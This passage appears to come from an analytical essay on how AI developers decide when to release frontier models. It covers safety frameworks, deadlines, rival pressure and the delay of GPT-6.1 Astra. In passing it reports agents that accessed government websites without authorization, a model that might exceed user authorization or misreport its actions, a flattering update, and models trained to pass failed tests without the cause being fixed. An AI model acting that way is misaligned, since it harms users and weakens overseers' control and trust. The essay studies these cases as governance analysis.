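This estimate is probably too high, because customers also buy more of the models they already use, but it leaves out customers who switch to a rival permanently. Zvi attributes the quarter's slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with competitors' models, which suggests that falling behind reduces sales.

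In the invented example, the first day of testing finds about two faults and saves $10 million. If each day of delay costs $68 million, a company that counted only its repair bills wouldn't test at all. For 46 days of testing to pay, each fault would have to cost $340 million, and few ordinary faults cost that much. Long tests make commercial sense for such a company mainly because a few faults could be ruinous, through lawsuits, lost trust or a government suspension like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

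Delays also use up staff time. The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned, according to Axios, were almost 3% of its 5,300 employees. But many of the weaknesses they worked on would have needed attention anyway.

Anthropic warned investors about both haste and delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue, according to quotes on the blog Tech Trenches. It also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Zvi thought that the document as a whole played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and read it as ruling out a slowdown that rivals didn't join. The postponement a month later suggests that he was partly wrong.

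### Whether the delay was cheap, or real

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the six-week delay will cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes. Investors also had some warning, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

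The blog mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when pre-training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. Meanwhile, the products that bring in money, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, kept coming out. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who had a broader doubt in June, when the company suggested a coordinated global slowdown. He thought that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

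A delay in pre-training affects only later models, so the criticism that the current products arrived on time is a little unfair. Anthropic's separate hold on general releases did delay some launches. The stronger objection is that rivals can't verify the pre-training delay. If they would stop only when others stop, as in *Racing to Ruin*, a delay they can't verify gives them little reason to slow down. METR's staff inside Anthropic could probably confirm when a training run starts, and publishing that date would reveal few trade secrets.

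### The case for speed

Releasing a model late delays its benefits to users. A better model may help a researcher find a treatment sooner or a small company find its security flaws before a criminal does. Amodei includes medicine and poverty reduction among his reasons for building AI. Most users already have an older model or a competitor's, so they miss only the improvement while they wait.

Developers also learn things from a release that they can't learn from testing. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of capabilities that could go undiscovered until after deployment. This is a good reason to shorten tests that have stopped finding anything, as long as users will notice the remaining faults and the company can reverse them.

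The stopping formula can also include the model's benefit to users. With $15 million of public harm per fault, the best stopping time was day 74. If the new model is also worth $3 million a day to its users beyond what they pay, each day of delay costs $4 million in total, and the best stopping time is day 46 again. A developer that counts the harm to the public but ignores the benefit to users will test for too long.

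But a calculation for the public should leave out the company's own loss if a rival gains the same amount. Without that $1 million a day, the best time to stop testing is day 52. The company therefore has a commercial reason to release its model six days earlier than is best for the public, even though it has counted all the harm.

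## Who decides, and how a deadline enters the decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who weigh the company's reasons for an early launch against the remaining dangers also answer for its revenue. Safety staff advise them, and directors supervise them. Both companies publish their procedures, so outsiders know who is supposed to do what, but they rarely learn who argued for waiting.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
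|---|---|---|
| Assesses the danger | Research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | The company's own experts on each subject |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues who criticize the draft, and usually some outsiders |
| Decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Supervises | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

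### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. They also write a Safeguards Report on the model's protections and how well they work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards the model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's committee oversees the decision.

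Under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee has formal authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

The framework leaves leadership a lot of room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer structure but complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

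It also did not specify safeguards for its highest level, Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had. So when Astra approached the level in August 2026, OpenAI had to write the standard while Astra's release was pending. It published its account of the required safeguards on September 1, two days before the first customers got access. The standard may be good, but OpenAI wrote it knowing which model it would apply to, and outsiders had almost no time to criticize it.

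OpenAI promised to revise the framework after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the three stages a model now passes through: research in isolated computer environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is an improvement because the people who want to proceed now have to make the argument. But OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so outsiders can't tell which decisions reach either body.

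Accounts also differ on who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding it. The company said that research leaders for each kind of danger all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate fields now hold the responsibility. This arrangement can work well for one danger at a time, but it makes Jain's own view of the whole model more important.

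### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version in less than five months. Under the policy, company experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided.

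Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, so most launches fall between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant individual releases. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

The officer therefore seems to have a veto, and its value depends on who holds the post. When Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A co-founder can contradict the chief executive more easily than most employees, but he has more to gain from the company's success.

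The trustees are supposed to have no such interest. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's original plan, in which five trustees without a financial stake would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees influence launches mainly through the directors they choose. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. However, the reviewers get the report only after the executives approve it and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can easily come too late to affect a launch.

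The directors and trustees have to give their own approval in one situation, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other developers already create. An extra check is sensible here because executives under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

### Other developers

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research institute, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first.

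Google DeepMind's framework is less specific about who decides. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached one of the company's danger levels can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body has found its safety case adequate. The framework does not identify which executive has the final say.

Meta's February 2025 framework tied the decision more directly to the danger. The company would not release a model at its "high" risk level, and would stop developing one at its "critical" level, unless it could reduce the risk. In August 2025, xAI set numerical limits for some of its tests. A number is harder to reinterpret on launch day than a word such as "adequate", though a company can still choose a lenient limit.

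### Caution that depends on rivals

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to first confirming that the risks have changed and to publicly acknowledging any adjustment.

The clause makes some sense, because a safeguard protects few people if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But nobody can measure the overall risk precisely, so a small increase is easy to overlook. If ten developers relax their safeguards one after another, and each adds 5% to the total, the risk grows by

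$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

Each of them could honestly believe that it had made no meaningful difference.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

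Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate its own AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

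Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is also when a company feels the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, and it put a hold on new releases in November 2026 even though it was not bound to.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether a model is highly capable. It has revised the definition twice since February and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. In July it specified that a large speed-up from AI doesn't count if other factors offset it and leave the overall pace of progress unchanged. It explained that the threshold should mark the point where progress starts to accelerate sharply.

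In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though readers could easily have thought it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that Anthropic employees had explicitly described the policy as a firm commitment in almost every conversation on the subject, and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it.

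Karnofsky is right about the text, since even the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed an alternative to a full stop. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels." But the commenter has the better point about trust, because employees and outsiders had relied on what staff told them.

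The new wording is probably a more honest description of what Anthropic would do. The main loss is that an employee who wants to delay a dangerous model can no longer point to a written promise and has to win the argument on its merits each time. Many other developers have followed Anthropic's example before, so some may also follow this change.

At the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of ability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they argued this would protect careful companies from a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI cited its September pause in training and evaluation, which it said had made it lose ground to competitors.

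To measure ability, OpenAI favors perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, so for now it doesn't give anyone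 new power to stop a launch.

### How a fixed date changes a review

Once the leadership announces a launch date, the burden of proof shifts from the people who want to launch the model to the people who want to wait, who now have to show that it isn't ready. Many test results are ambiguous, so this shift can change the decision even if the tests stay the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 100 candidates over the years, of which 20 have a serious fault. Of the 20 faulty candidates, 8 clearly fail the company's tests, 4 clearly pass and 8 get an ambiguous result. Of the 80 sound candidates, 4 fail by mistake, 56 clearly pass and 20 get an ambiguous result.

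| What the company does with ambiguous results | Faulty candidates released | Sound candidates held back |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the model | 4 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Releases the model | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Releasing the ambiguous candidates triples the number of faulty launches, even though nobody has cut a test. A manager may not notice, because 20 of the 28 ambiguous candidates are sound. After several successful launches, the manager will probably conclude that the testers worry too much. A better rule would give only the ambiguous candidates another week of tests, but a fixed date prevents this.

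OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, is a real example of this burden. Expert testers could say only that the model felt slightly "off", which was not enough to stop the release of a version that users liked.

GPT-5.2 is a weaker example. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and Altman soon declared a "code red", telling staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, although some employees had reportedly asked for more time. OpenAI said it had worked on the model for months and denied that the code red had set the date. More time might only have improved the product, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI skipped a safety test. The case suggests that competition made it harder for employees to get a delay, but not that the model was unsafe.

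Since August 2026, OpenAI has put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue in one part of its internal work. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing a training run for an hour is much less disruptive than postponing a launch, but a company could apply the same rule to an unresolved test result.

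### Favorable readings and changed rules

Ambiguity can also affect what a company concludes from its tests. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the separate sabotage report so that it would not depend on those assessments alone.

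That was a reasonable response, even if the report was late. Nobody has shown that the launch date influenced the judgment, but under time pressure a subjective judgment is easier to push toward the convenient answer than a score.

A company can also change the rule a model has to meet. On April 15, 2025, one day before it released o3, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought OpenAI should at least keep studying it under the framework.

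Anthropic made a smaller change a month later. Its stronger security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders, employees working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement for other sophisticated insiders too. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting past the safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

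Both explanations are plausible, and the timing alone doesn't prove that either company changed its rules to save a launch. A new framework often comes out alongside a new model because the same people work on both. But a company could avoid this suspicion by applying a looser rule starting with the next model, and a stricter one immediately. This would not delay a model that already met the old rule.

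A deadline set by the safety policy itself can also damage a review. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said that the extra time had made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic relaxed the rule after breaking it, but its reason was good, since hurried testing produces poor evidence.

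### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced a delay because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The timing was awkward for a company that wanted to impress customers, because Altman was due to give the main speech at its annual developer conference the next day, as Beaumont reports.

The concerns were whether the model would stay within what the user had authorized and accurately report what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, explains that both matter more once agents can use files, accounts and outside services. He thought OpenAI was right to halt the rollout, but noted that it had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

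The decision was easier partly because GPT-6 Astra had reached its first customers 25 days earlier, so OpenAI still had a flagship to sell after giving up an improvement. That can't fully explain the decision, because ChatGPT also had a working model in April 2025, and OpenAI launched the flattering update anyway.

The test results seem to have mattered more. OpenAI had built tests for unauthorized actions after the Hugging Face incident, so the researchers could base their objection on measurements as well as impressions. OpenAI did launch the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 despite a measured decline, because tests with users seemed to contradict it. It doesn't appear to have had a contradicting result for GPT-6.1 Astra.

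Recent incidents also made the fault hard to dismiss. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Releasing a model that was more persistent but more likely to overstep its instructions would have contradicted that pause. If the agents had then broken into another company, OpenAI could not credibly have claimed that the break-in was unforeseeable.

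Public scrutiny was also unusually strong. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while both reportedly prepared to go public.

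All these conditions were present at once, so one case can't show which was essential. Most likely, OpenAI delayed because it had a clear result about a kind of failure that had just embarrassed it in public, and because the existing Astra made the delay easier to accept. This is not entirely reassuring, because the case for delay would have been much weaker for a new kind of fault, with no recent incident and no test designed to find it.

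The next decision may be harder. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in the same collection of comments that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI will need tests that the repaired model has not trained on, or it may release a model that scores better but still has the same fault.

### Employees who want to stop a launch

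Staff usually see a problem before directors do. At Anthropic, employees can report a suspected breach of the safety policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can check the executives' reasoning.

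These protections help employees speak up, but they don't let anyone stop a launch. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold a release while it investigates a report, so a complaint made two days before the launch may lead to a finding two weeks after it. The protections also apply to breaches of the policy, so they don't cover a review that was hurried but compliant. An automatic hold for serious complaints would fix the timing problem, but employees could abuse it, so the company would have to keep it short and let the board end it early.

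Outsiders have even less influence over an individual decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Barez welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day after that decision, but the accord changes little because it is also voluntary.
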